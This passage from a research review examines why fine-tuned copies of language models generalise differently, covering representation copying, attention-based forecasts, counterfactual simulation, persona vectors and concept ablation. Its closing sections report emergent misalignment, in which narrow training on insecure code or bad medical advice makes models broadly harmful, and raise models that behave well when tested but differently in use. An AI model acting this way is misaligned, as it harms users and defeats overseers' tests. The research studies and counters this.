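Yang and Park then tested whether the difference lies in how the models represent the cities. Here, a city's representation is the model's vector for it after the fifth of six layers.

In a separate version of the experiment, adding each city's true coordinates to the residual stream throughout training raised accuracy on the mixed questions from 17 to 90 percent. Giving each city another city's coordinates instead left accuracy at 17 percent. The improvement therefore came from the correct map, not just from having a consistent label for each city.

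Next, they tried to transfer a representation from one of the best models to two of the worst. They continued pretraining the weak models with a penalty on the squared difference between their activity at layer 5 and the strong model's. They kept this penalty during fine-tuning. For comparison, they trained the weak models to match the strong model's output probabilities instead. Accuracy on the mixed questions, in percent, was:

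| | Weak model 1 | Weak model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 9.6 | 7.5 |
| Copying the strong model's behaviour | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| Copying the strong model's representation | 28.0 | 27.1 |

Copying behaviour did make the outputs more alike, raising agreement between the models' top predictions on the pretraining text from 81 percent to between 83 and 84 percent. But models can agree on familiar text for different internal reasons, as copies A and B do in the invented example.

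The transfer worked well only when the penalty stayed on during fine-tuning. Without it, one weak model reached 20 percent and then fell back to 13 percent, and the other reached only 10 percent. The penalty therefore both provides a better starting point and prevents fine-tuning from undoing the change.

To check whether the benefit depended on the source, the researchers copied representations from 274 models into one weak model. The weak model improved more when the source model generalised well under a similar constraint on its own representation (r = 0.70). In a smaller test with 29 source models, the gains did not increase with the source models' scores after ordinary fine-tuning (r = −0.21), so a model that does well after ordinary fine-tuning is not necessarily the best one to copy.

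Copying a representation from another model could even supply a connection that was missing from pretraining. None of the 30 fine-tuning runs on models that had never been trained on statements linking the two regions passed the 20.5 percent threshold. In 25 further runs, adding such statements after pretraining did not help either. Copying the representation from a model trained on both regions together raised accuracy from 8 to 32 percent.

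### The test in Pythia

Yang and Park repeated the copying experiment in two small language models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, each available in ten versions with different pretraining seeds. They fine-tuned these on facts about 400 invented people, such as the city each person lives in and the country that city is in. The training data also stated which country 240 of the people live in. They then tested the models on the countries of the other 160, which required combining two facts.

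After ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy ranged from 21 to 32 percent across the ten versions of the smaller model and from 30 to 54 percent across those of the larger one. In the smaller model, copying a strong version's representation at layer 10 of 12 raised the weakest version's accuracy from 22 to 40 percent. As a control, holding the weak version to its own original representation raised its accuracy to only 26 percent. Copying at layer 2 did no better than this control.

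In the larger model, which has 24 layers, copying at layers 20 and 22 beat the control in 22 of 24 combinations of settings and models. Copying behaviour again left accuracy close to that of ordinary fine-tuning, even though the two versions then agreed on 92 to 96 percent of next tokens.

These results show that the effect of copying extends beyond the artificial world of cities. They give less support to the idea that some pretraining seeds are simply lucky, because one of the larger model's two source versions itself scored only 30 percent after ordinary fine-tuning, about as low as the weakest version. The researchers had chosen it because it did well when they limited changes to its representation. The test also measures whether a model can combine facts, and the researchers did not identify a rival heuristic that produced the wrong answers.

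### Identifying the better models without unfamiliar inputs

Most of the city models learned the fine-tuning questions, whether or not they generalised. Yang and Park suspected that the models that generalised less well learned the questions by reshaping their representations to fit the training examples. Consistent with this, models whose weights changed more during fine-tuning tended to generalise worse (r = −0.40).

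To test the idea, they fine-tuned all 278 models again with a penalty that kept each model's layer-5 activity close to its own recent state. Many models could then no longer learn the task well, with accuracy on new questions about a single region ranging from 10 to 86 percent. The correlation between this accuracy and performance on the mixed questions rose from 0.51 to 0.67.

Limiting the changes therefore made an ordinary in-distribution test more informative, but it did not fix the worst models. One of them scored between 6 and 9 percent on the mixed questions under every version of the penalty the researchers tried.

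They also tried to identify good models before fine-tuning. They gave each pretrained model angle questions and trained a linear probe to predict the correct angle from the activity at the equals sign, where the answer would begin. Each of the probe's training questions used cities from only one region.

The 27 models with the highest probe scores, about a tenth of the total, included 7 of the 15 that later reached at least 30 percent. Selecting 27 models at random would find one or two. Still, 20 of the 27 high-scoring models did not reach 30 percent.

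The 27 models with the lowest pretraining loss included only two of the good ones, compared with seven for the probe, but these numbers are small and the difference was not statistically clear. Across all 278 models, accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning correlated slightly more strongly with pretraining loss (−0.41) than with the probe (0.32). The probe was a better predictor of accuracy when the researchers limited changes to the representation (r = 0.64).

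Simple measurements of the map's shape, such as how far apart the two regions lay, predicted almost nothing. The copying experiments show that representations affect generalisation, but Yang and Park could not identify which property of a representation makes the difference. (The next section considers other internal signs, including attention patterns.)

### Competing routes, representations and training noise

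Three things could explain why fine-tuned copies of a model fail on different inputs. The copies may rely to different degrees on the same competing algorithms. They may represent the inputs differently, so that some copies lack the information a sound algorithm needs. Or they may use the same strategy, with training noise causing small random shifts in many individual decisions.

Much of the variation in ordinary test scores is noise. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports fine-tuning BERT-Base, the size that McCoy and colleagues used, 1,000 times on a small paraphrase task. The standard deviation of the error rate between runs was 0.80 percentage points on the test set, but only an estimated 0.21 points for an unlimited supply of similar examples. Most of the apparent differences in quality therefore came from the particular examples in the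 test. For the larger BERT-Large, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08 points, so most of its variation reflected real differences between runs.

Noise of this kind would largely average out over many unrelated sentences, but HANS builds its sentences from templates, so a small shift in one decision could change the answers to many similar sentences at once. Wide ranges of scores, such as 0 to 66 percent on one type of sentence, therefore do not prove that the copies follow entirely different rules. The two groups of copies also did worse on different heuristics, which is stronger evidence that their rules differ.

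The city experiments are strong evidence that representations matter, but they are less informative about competing routes. Layer 5 is the model's second-to-last layer, so its activity contains the results of most of the computation. Copying it could transfer a better map, a better balance between routes, or both. The same applies to Pythia, where copying worked only in deep layers. The experiment with true coordinates avoids this problem, but it shows only that a correct map is enough for good performance, not that differences between maps explain all the differences between ordinary models.

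The two explanations could also be connected. A model with a separate map for each region could answer every question about a single region, but the mixed questions require a shared map. Using separate maps would then work like a heuristic, and the representation formed in pretraining would determine whether the model had a better method for fine-tuning to strengthen. Yang and Park did not show that a single model contains both methods, so this is only a possible interpretation.

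Separating the three causes would take a two-stage experiment. The first stage would combine several pretraining seeds with several fine-tuning seeds, as Yang and Park did. If a model's failures stay the same when only the fine-tuning seed changes, noise in fine-tuning is not the main cause.

The second stage would apply the earlier tests for competing routes to one copy that fails and one that succeeds, without changing either copy's representation of the input. In the invented example, reducing copy A's heuristic weight from 1.0 to 0.9, the value in copy B, would change the margin from −0.10 to 0.05 and correct the error. If such changes have no effect but replacing the representation before it reaches the routes does, the representation is the more likely cause.

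This second stage is the most important missing experiment for the BERT copies. It would probably be difficult, because Bhaskar and colleagues found that sound and unsound behaviour share a core of attention heads, so adjusting a shared head would change both at once.

### Why different seeds matter in different experiments

McCoy and colleagues found large differences between models fine-tuned with different seeds, whereas Yang and Park found that the pretraining seed mattered much more than the fine-tuning seed. These results conflict less than they seem to, because McCoy and colleagues used only one pretrained model and so could not measure the effect of pretraining. They predicted that repeating pretraining would increase the variation.

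Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, tested this by pretraining BERT 25 times and fine-tuning each version five times. They compared the copies' answers on individual examples:

| | Same pretraining seed (% agreement) | Different pretraining seeds (% agreement) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MNLI examples | 93.6 | 90.1 |
| HANS examples that contradict the heuristics | 88.3 | 81.9 |

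Both seeds matter in BERT. On the HANS examples, copies disagreed 11.7 percent of the time when only the fine-tuning seed differed and 18.1 percent of the time when both seeds differed, so about two thirds of the disagreement was present even without a change in pretraining. The fine-tuning seed seems to matter more in BERT than in Yang and Park's results, although their 74 percent is not directly comparable because it concerns a model's overall accuracy rather than its answers to individual questions.

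One likely reason is that fine-tuning BERT involves more randomness. Each copy gets a new classifier with random starting weights, whereas the fine-tuning seed in the city experiment changed only the order of the examples. Juneja and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since training the classifier first made the barriers between copies much smaller. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because training the classifier first had little effect on how the copies scored on overlap sentences.

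The models may also differ in what they learn in pretraining. A pretrained BERT probably already has most of what it needs to detect repeated words and to use sentence structure, so small random differences in fine-tuning can decide which has more influence. Most of the city models seem to lack a usable shared map, and fine-tuning can't easily create one, whatever the seed. The best city models have a good enough map that the seed hardly matters. On this view, BERT resembles the borderline city models, whose scores also varied widely between fine-tuning seeds. This is an inference from separate experiments, and no one has tested it directly.

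*Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning*, a post on the Alignment Forum, offers another explanation, which is that fine-tuning gives less consistent results when pretraining stops long before the model has finished improving. BERT had much less pretraining than RoBERTa, whose copies did not form clear groups, but the two models differ in other ways too. The post also notes that models fine-tuned more consistently would not necessarily generalise well, which would fit the many city models that failed whatever the fine-tuning seed. It describes its argument as speculation that experiments could test.

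A direct test would be to fine-tune several pretrained versions of one model many times each, using checkpoints from different stages of pretraining. Half the runs could start with the same classifier weights and half with different ones. If the new classifier causes most of the variation in BERT, the runs that start with the same classifier weights should fail on much more similar inputs. If the length of pretraining matters more, the fine-tuning seed should have less effect at later checkpoints, whether or not the runs start with the same classifier weights.

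## Whether a model's internals predict the rule it will follow

If copies of a model score alike on familiar inputs and then fail on different unfamiliar ones, it would help to know in advance which rule each copy will follow. The simplest test is to run each copy on unfamiliar inputs, but this works only if someone can think of the right inputs and obtain them. Several research groups have therefore tried to predict behaviour from activity inside the model.

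A forecast from a model's internals is useful only if it is more accurate than forecasts that are easier to make. The training settings, the training loss or a handful of test questions may already predict the rule well enough. In the pretraining-seed experiments of the previous section, for example, a probe of internal activity predicted accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning slightly worse than the pretraining loss did.

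### Attention to misplaced parentheses

Li and colleagues tried to predict which rule each of their 270 parenthesis classifiers would follow after training on strings that all fit both a counting rule and a nesting rule. They examined each model's attention at the end-of-string token, where the model gives its answer, and used only familiar strings.

A string violates the nesting rule wherever the closing parentheses so far outnumber the opening ones. In "())(()", the running count of opening minus closing parentheses is 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0, so the only violation is at the third symbol. An attention head separates violations from other positions if every violation gets more attention than every other position, or if every violation gets less. Li and colleagues call a head hierarchical if it does this on at least 80 percent of the familiar strings that contain both kinds of position.

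Nearly all the hierarchical heads were one of two types. Violation-detecting heads consistently attend more to violations. Sign-matching heads do so only when the last symbol is a violation, and otherwise attend more to the other positions. Among models with hierarchical heads, 81 percent had only sign-matching heads, 9 percent had only violation-detecting heads, and 8 percent had both.

No one-layer model had a hierarchical head, and none learned the nesting rule. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96 percent of those with a hierarchical head rejected more than half of the unfamiliar strings, as the nesting rule requires. But only 68 percent of the models that rejected more than half had such a head. A hierarchical head is therefore a good sign that a model will use the nesting rule, but the absence of one is less informative. One possible reason, suggested by earlier theoretical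 work, is that a transformer can check nesting while attending equally to every position.

### How the forecasts compare with simpler ones

To test the forecasts on new models, Li and colleagues compared three kinds of information: whether the model had a hierarchical head; 15 general attention statistics, such as the largest attention weight, that do not refer to nesting; and the model's training settings alone (depth, width and weight decay).

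The table gives the AUROC, which is the probability that a forecast ranks a randomly chosen nesting model above a randomly chosen model of another kind. Guessing gives 0.5. For the middle column, the researchers fitted the forecasts on 150 randomly chosen models and tested them on the other 120. For the last column, they tested the forecasts on models with a combination of depth and weight decay that was left out of the fitting.

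| Information used | New models, familiar settings | New models, new settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When the outcomes for similar models are already known, the training settings best predict which rule a model will follow, and there is no need to look inside it. For a new combination of settings, they are almost useless, but the model's attention patterns still help.

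Copies that differ only in their seed also have the same settings, so the settings can't be used to tell them apart. Yet changing only the starting weights or only the data order sometimes changed accuracy on unfamiliar strings by more than 90 percentage points. In every combination of depth and weight decay that produced models both above and below 50 percent accuracy, the typical model without a hierarchical head did no better than the bottom quarter of models with one.

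A behavioural test on ten random unfamiliar strings would probably predict a model's rule more accurately than any of the three forecasts. A counting model accepts every unfamiliar string, whereas a model that rejects 90 percent of them would accept more than half of the ten only about once in 7,000 tests. The test would therefore be enough to distinguish clear cases, although some three-layer models fall between these two behaviours.

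Internals would be more useful if nobody had strings on which the two rules give different answers. But the hierarchical-head test requires knowing the nesting rule, and anyone who knows both rules can easily write such a string. The attention statistics do not require this knowledge, but they do require a set of similar models whose behaviour on unfamiliar strings is already known, which is rarely available for large models.

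### Turning statements into questions

Li and colleagues also studied 79 small language models that turn statements into yes-or-no questions. For example, "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A model could do this by moving the first auxiliary verb to the front or by moving the auxiliary of the main clause. The two rules agree on all the training sentences but disagree on "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", where the first rule wrongly moves "doesn't" and the second correctly moves "does".

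These models match the puzzle of similar copies more closely. They differ essentially only in their seed and all score perfectly on familiar sentences, so no one could tell them apart by their architecture, training settings or results on an ordinary test.

The researchers looked for a head in the first three of six layers that, just before the question begins, gives more than 20 percent of its attention to the main clause's auxiliary. It had to do so on at least 80 percent of the familiar sentences. Of the 79 models, 59 had such a head. The reported precision and recall imply that about 45 of those 59 (76 percent) mostly followed the main-clause rule on unfamiliar sentences, compared with about 8 of the other 20 (40 percent). The AUROC was 0.76, compared with 0.72 for the general attention statistics.

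The forecast is clearly better than chance but far from reliable. This may be partly because the main clause's auxiliary is also the first one in familiar sentences. A head that attends to the first auxiliary would therefore pass the same test, even though it would better suit the other rule.

The test also has to identify heads by what they do, because the same kind of head may be in different places in different copies. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) compared nine seeds of each of four small Pythia models. In all of them, heads that attend to the previous token appeared at around 1,000 training steps, but their positions in the network were less consistent. A forecast based on one particular head in one copy might therefore fail in another.

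So far, the evidence that attention on familiar inputs can predict which rule a whole model will follow comes only from small models trained on synthetic tasks. The parenthesis classifiers have at most about 153,000 parameters, and the question models have about 19 million. Li and colleagues expect the approach to be harder in larger models, where a single head usually matters less and researchers may not know which rules to look for.

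### Heads that suppress the rule they predict

An attention head can indicate which rule a model will follow without helping to carry out that rule. To find out what the hierarchical heads contribute, Li and colleagues forced every head in each parenthesis classifier to attend equally to all positions. They changed all the heads at once so that models with different numbers of hierarchical heads received the same treatment.

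Models with violation-detecting heads became worse at rejecting badly nested strings, as expected if those heads support the nesting rule, but models with sign-matching heads became better at it. Replacing each head's attention with its average pattern, or changing one head at a time, gave similar results. The sign-matching heads therefore seem to suppress the rule, even though models that have them are more likely to follow it.

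The way these heads work suggests a reason. Every unfamiliar string has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, so its last symbol is never a violation. A sign-matching head therefore attends to the positions that obey the nesting rule and less to the violations, which could make a badly nested string look acceptable. On a familiar string with too many closing parentheses, the last symbol is a violation, so the same head attends to the violations, which could help the model classify the string correctly.

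Li and colleagues similarly suggest that these heads may malfunction on unfamiliar strings, or may just be a side effect of learning the nesting rule. They do not think the heads are left over from earlier in training, because weight decay should help remove circuits that are no longer useful, but it made these heads more common.

However, the heads that suppress the rule are not exactly the ones used in the forecasts. The researchers found the suppression when they classified heads by their attention on unfamiliar strings. The forecasts classify heads by their attention on familiar strings, and under that classification, ablating either type tended to reduce accuracy on unfamiliar strings. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings switched to consistently favouring violations on unfamiliar ones. The results show that a head's attention can correlate with the rule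 without the head causing the model to follow it, but they don't show that most of the signs used in the forecasts work against the rule.

In the question models, ablating the predictive heads changed average accuracy on unfamiliar sentences by less than one percentage point, and accuracy on familiar sentences stayed perfect. Those heads seem to do little to support or suppress the main-clause rule, unless other components compensate for their loss.

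### Why ablation on familiar inputs can mislead

Forcing equal attention reduced the parenthesis classifiers' accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 percent on average, but it had large effects on unfamiliar strings. The two effects were weakly correlated across models (0.24). A researcher who ablated heads and tested only familiar strings would have concluded that attention patterns hardly matter.

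Li and colleagues suggest that redundant circuits compensate for the ablation on familiar inputs but become unreliable elsewhere. This would resemble the backup heads in GPT-2 small, some of which also behaved differently from the heads they replaced. But the correlation may be weak partly for the simpler reason that accuracy on familiar inputs barely changed in most models, which left too little variation for it to track another quantity closely.

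Either way, the result is a reason for caution about the evidence for routes in larger models. Many of the ablation studies in earlier sections measured damage only on inputs the model normally handles well, and a component that looks unnecessary on those inputs may still determine the answer on an unusual one.

### A rule that appears only on unfamiliar strings

The hierarchical-head test cannot identify the models that judge unfamiliar strings by their first symbol, because no one-layer model has a hierarchical head. Training settings only partly predict which models these are. Of the 30 one-layer models trained without weight decay, 18 used the first-symbol rule on unfamiliar strings, while every one trained with weight decay counted.

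These 18 models made nearly identical decisions. They rejected about 55 percent of the unfamiliar strings, which matches the share that begin with a closing parenthesis.

Li and colleagues' main evidence for a vestigial circuit comes from earlier in training, when many one-layer models that would later count also rejected about 55 percent of the unfamiliar strings. To check that this was not a coincidence, they examined the models' individual decisions at the five saved checkpoints. One-layer models with accuracy between 54 and 56 percent almost always followed the first symbol. Deeper models sometimes passed through the same range without using that rule, so accuracy alone does not identify the rule.

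The researchers did not isolate the circuit. A stronger test would be to remove it from a trained model and check whether the model then counts when given unfamiliar strings. If the explanation is right, a record of the rules a model followed earlier in training could be a better warning than its final accuracy. But the experiments show such leftover rules only in one-layer networks trained on a simple task.

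### Checking whether the usual mechanism is at work

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, reach a more favourable conclusion about causal evidence, but they asked a different question, whether one model will answer a particular unfamiliar prompt correctly. Most of their experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an ordinary language model.

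They began with a proposed algorithm for each task and searched the residual stream for directions that carry the model's intermediate results. When the task is to complete a sentence with the right name, the intermediate result is whether the answer is the first or the second name mentioned. If the directions are right, copying the activity along them from one prompt into another should change the answer as the algorithm predicts.

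Their best method, counterfactual simulation, uses these directions to check a new prompt:

1. Run the model on the new prompt and record its activity along the directions.
2. Copy that activity into several other prompts that the model has already answered correctly.
3. Measure how often the new answers are the ones the algorithm predicts.

For instance, if the new prompt calls for the second name, the model should now answer each of the other prompts with that prompt's own second name. If it often doesn't, the model probably did not compute the intermediate result in the usual way, and its answer to the new prompt is less likely to be right.

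The researchers compared this with the model's confidence (the probability it gave to its own answer) and with probes trained to recognise wrong answers. The other tasks were judging whether a price lies between two limits, recalling facts, answering multiple-choice exam questions and following instructions. They tested two changes to the prompts for each task, such as a different language or added spelling mistakes, and chose changes that made the model less accurate. Each test contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The table gives the AUROC for four of the ten tests:

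| Task and change | Confidence (best version) | Probe at the end of the prompt | Probe on the intermediate result | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, different currency format | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Names, different language | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Facts, different worked examples | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Exam questions, distracting text | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.81 |

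Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of the ten tests. The price task shows that testing a predictor only on familiar prompts can mislead. On those prompts, the probe at the end of the prompt scored 0.96 and counterfactual simulation scored 0.91. With a different currency format, the probe's score fell to 0.63 and counterfactual simulation's fell to 0.86. The probe had evidently learned signs of error that did not carry over to the new format.

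Confidence is a useful baseline because it is available with every answer and requires no knowledge of the model's internals. When Huang and colleagues changed the language of the fact questions, it scored 0.91, compared with 0.94 for counterfactual simulation. On familiar exam questions, it did slightly better than counterfactual simulation. They attribute the exam result to their limited knowledge of the mechanism behind those answers, since questions on law and algebra have little in common except the multiple-choice format.

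These results do not contradict those of Li and colleagues, because Li and colleagues compared many models and Huang and colleagues compared many inputs to one model. A harmful head can be a good sign of the kind of model one has, but checking a particular answer requires information about how the model produced it. Not every representation that affects the answer is useful for this check. Huang and colleagues found some in early layers that strongly affected the answer but predicted errors poorly, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly.

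The method also has limits for forecasting failures. It requires running the model on the unfamiliar prompt before judging the answer, and then again for every prompt that receives the copied activity. A low score suggests that the model did not use its usual mechanism, but does not show which other mechanism, if any, produced the answer.

### Forecasting errors from overlapping concepts

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, tried to find difficult inputs without running the model on most of them. Their method starts from the idea that a model represents more concepts than its activity has dimensions, so the directions for different concepts have to overlap. If two directions overlap strongly, the model may confuse their concepts when it has to use both at once.

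They measure the overlap between two directions by their cosine similarity, ignoring its sign. For a combination of n directions a₁ to aₙ, the interference is

interference = the largest value, over i, of (1/n) × Σ |cos(aᵢ, aⱼ)|, summed over all j other than i

For two directions, the interference is half the absolute value of their cosine. A pair with a cosine of 0.6 has an interference of 0.3, while one with a cosine of 0.1 has an interference of 0.05, so the method predicts that the model is more likely to fail on the first pair.

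In one test, language models answered two-step questions, such as the birth year of the author of *1984*. The researchers kept only questions where the model could answer each step on its own, so a wrong answer meant it had failed to combine them. They took the directions from the model's activity on the two single-step questions, then ranked the two-step questions by interference.

The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when the failures are closer to the top of the ranking. A random ranking has an area equal to the failure rate.

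| Model | Random order | Ranked by interference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.784 | 0.873 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.786 | 0.836 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.603 | 0.699 |

The ranking helps, but it leaves many failures unexplained. In Llama-3.2-3B, the correlation between interference and a correct answer was only −0.21. Without first subtracting the average activity for each group of similar prompts, the ranking was slightly worse than a random order. Choosing which layer to use still required testing the model's behaviour on 10 percent of the examples.

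In another test, models had to recall facts in ten languages. Lu and colleagues measured the overlap between a model's activity on the English version of a question and the main directions of its activity on text in the other language. Ranking by this overlap beat a random order for every language in Llama-3.2-3B and in 19 of 20 cases across two other models. The exception was Chinese in Qwen2.5-14B. Lu and colleagues suggest that this model may retrieve some facts directly in Chinese, without going through a representation shared with English. That would explain the failure, because the method assumes that the model uses the shared representation.

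A random order is a weak baseline. Rare facts are probably harder to recall and combine, so counting how often they occur in the training text might identify many of the same failures. Such counts are rarely available for language models, so the researchers compared interference with frequency in small transformers that translate commands such as "jump twice" into actions. In 11 of 13 settings, interference was more strongly related to errors than either the frequency of the concepts or how often they occurred together, though the relationship was weak in all of them.

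The same small models provide the most relevant test for copies that fail on different inputs. The researchers trained copies on identical data with different seeds and kept 75, which had an average accuracy of 98.6 percent. For each copy, they compared how well its own interference ranking and the rankings from the other 74 predicted its errors. Counting from the worst predictor, a copy's own ranking came 42nd on average, compared with the 38th place expected if it were no better than the others. A copy's internals therefore contained only slightly more information about its particular errors than another copy's internals did.

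Interference could also explain errors even in a model with no competing rules. The model could apply one sound rule to every input and still fail when it confuses two concepts the rule needs.

### Forecasting what fine-tuning will change

Some researchers have tried to predict how fine-tuning will change a model, or to influence the change as it happens. They study traits and concepts rather than parallel algorithms in the strict sense, since a direction associated with flattery, for instance, is not a series of steps from a question to an answer. But the problem is similar, because a model can fit the same fine-tuning examples in several ways that lead to different behaviour elsewhere.

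Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes a method for finding a vector for a trait such as flattery, "evil" or making up facts. The researchers prompt a model to show the trait and then to avoid it, and take the difference in its internal activity as the vector. Adding the vector to the activity makes the model show the trait more, which is evidence that the vector helps cause the trait. They tested the method on Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

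They forecast a training set's effect by measuring how strongly its examples activate each vector. This worked well for the training sets they had built to produce unwanted traits, including some that looked unrelated to those traits. For example, training on a set of wrong answers to mathematics problems increased all three traits.

They also tested the method on real conversations between people and language models. They fine-tuned models on the conversations with the highest scores for a trait, on those with the lowest scores, and on random ones. The high-scoring conversations strengthened the trait more than the random ones did, and the low-scoring ones typically weakened it.

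This experiment included a baseline that does not look inside the model being trained. Before selecting the conversations, the researchers used a language model to remove those that openly showed the trait. The pattern remained, so the vectors had picked up something that the language model missed when it read the text. For example, requests for romantic role-play activated the flattery vector, and answers to vague questions made the model more likely to make things up.

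Another option is to fine-tune a model briefly on a sample of the data and then ask it questions. That would measure the change directly, but it needs a training run for every dataset, whereas the vectors can score individual examples before any training.

Such forecasts make sense only if fine-tuning preserves the directions they use. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) provides some evidence that it does. The researchers extracted vectors for "evil" at 14 points in the pretraining of an OLMo model and added them to an instruction-tuned version of the model. All six vectors from 2.9 trillion tokens onwards increased the trait by a statistically significant amount, but only one of the eight earlier vectors did. The vector from 6 trillion tokens had a stronger effect than the last one, so more pretraining did not always make the vectors more effective.

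### Blocking an unwanted solution

If researchers can identify the concept behind an unwanted way of generalising, they may be able to stop the model from using it during fine-tuning. This is the aim of concept ablation fine-tuning, a method introduced by kh4dien, Casademunt and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*. For a concept with direction v, of length 1, the method replaces the internal activity h with

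h − (h · v)v

This removes the part of h along v and leaves the rest unchanged. If the model cannot use the concept while learning the task, it has to rely on other concepts, which may generalise differently.

The researchers applied concept ablation to emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code, can make a model behave harmfully on unrelated topics. With this method, their models learned to write insecure code without becoming generally misaligned. The method also made models less sensitive to misleading cues, even when every training example contained the cue.

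That last result is especially relevant to rival rules that agree on every training example. *Steering Fine-Tuning Generalization with Targeted Concept Ablation* (Casademunt, Juang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, tested the method on tasks in which several policies fit the training data. One task contained a misleading association with gender, which the method removed completely. In the other, each prompt contained two multiple-choice questions and the model had to learn which one to answer. The method succeeded in 10 of 16 versions.

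These experiments are stronger evidence than a correlation that a concept affects generalisation, because changing what the model can use during training changes what it learns. But they do not show that researchers can reliably predict the outcome. Someone still has to recognise which concepts are unwanted, and the method failed in 6 of the 16 versions of the two-question task.

Anthropic's researchers have also tried the opposite change, which is to add the vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning and take it away afterwards. The added vector already supplies the trait, so training has less reason to change the weights to produce it. This limited the unwanted traits with little or no loss of general ability. Subtracting the vector from a finished model also worked, but made the model less capable. (RASteer, which strengthens selected attention heads, likewise changes a finished model.)

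The obvious alternative to all these methods is to change the training data. Adding a few examples where the wanted and unwanted rules give different answers may be enough, as in the invented case of copies A and B. kh4dien and colleagues note that this is not always possible. A model might behave as intended in every test but differently once people use it, so the developer would have no examples of the problem to correct.

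### Why training favours a general solution

In emergent misalignment, a model learns to behave badly in general, even though its training examples require it only in one area. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) tested whether this happens because the model can't learn to behave badly in that area alone.

A model can learn to give bad advice only about medicine, but ordinary fine-tuning tends not to produce this result. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, an earlier post on the same work, describes training models on bad medical advice with an added penalty for changing their answers on other subjects. The resulting models gave bad medical advice but answered general questions normally. This worked with low-rank corrections of rank 1 and rank 32, and even when the only change was a single vector added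 to the model's activations.

Soligo and colleagues then compared the two solutions and found the general one more stable and more efficient. This resembles Varma and colleagues' explanation of grokking, in which training favours the circuit that needs smaller weights to produce the same output. In both cases, training reaches or keeps some solutions more easily than others that fit the same examples. Unlike in grokking, where researchers want the more efficient solution, the more efficient solution here is the more harmful one.

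Measurements of stability and efficiency could eventually help forecast which solution a model will learn. At present they mainly explain a known result, because the researchers had to train both solutions before comparing them. Human judgement was not a reliable substitute, since experts in a survey registered before the results were known failed to predict that narrow training would cause general misalignment.

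Once fine-tuning is complete, though, a small behavioural test is hard to improve on. A few questions about subjects unrelated to the fine-tuning data can reveal that a model has become generally misaligned. Internal measurements would be more valuable for a model that behaves well whenever someone tests it. The experiments with insecure code and medical advice do not cover that case, because those models show their misalignment in ordinary answers.
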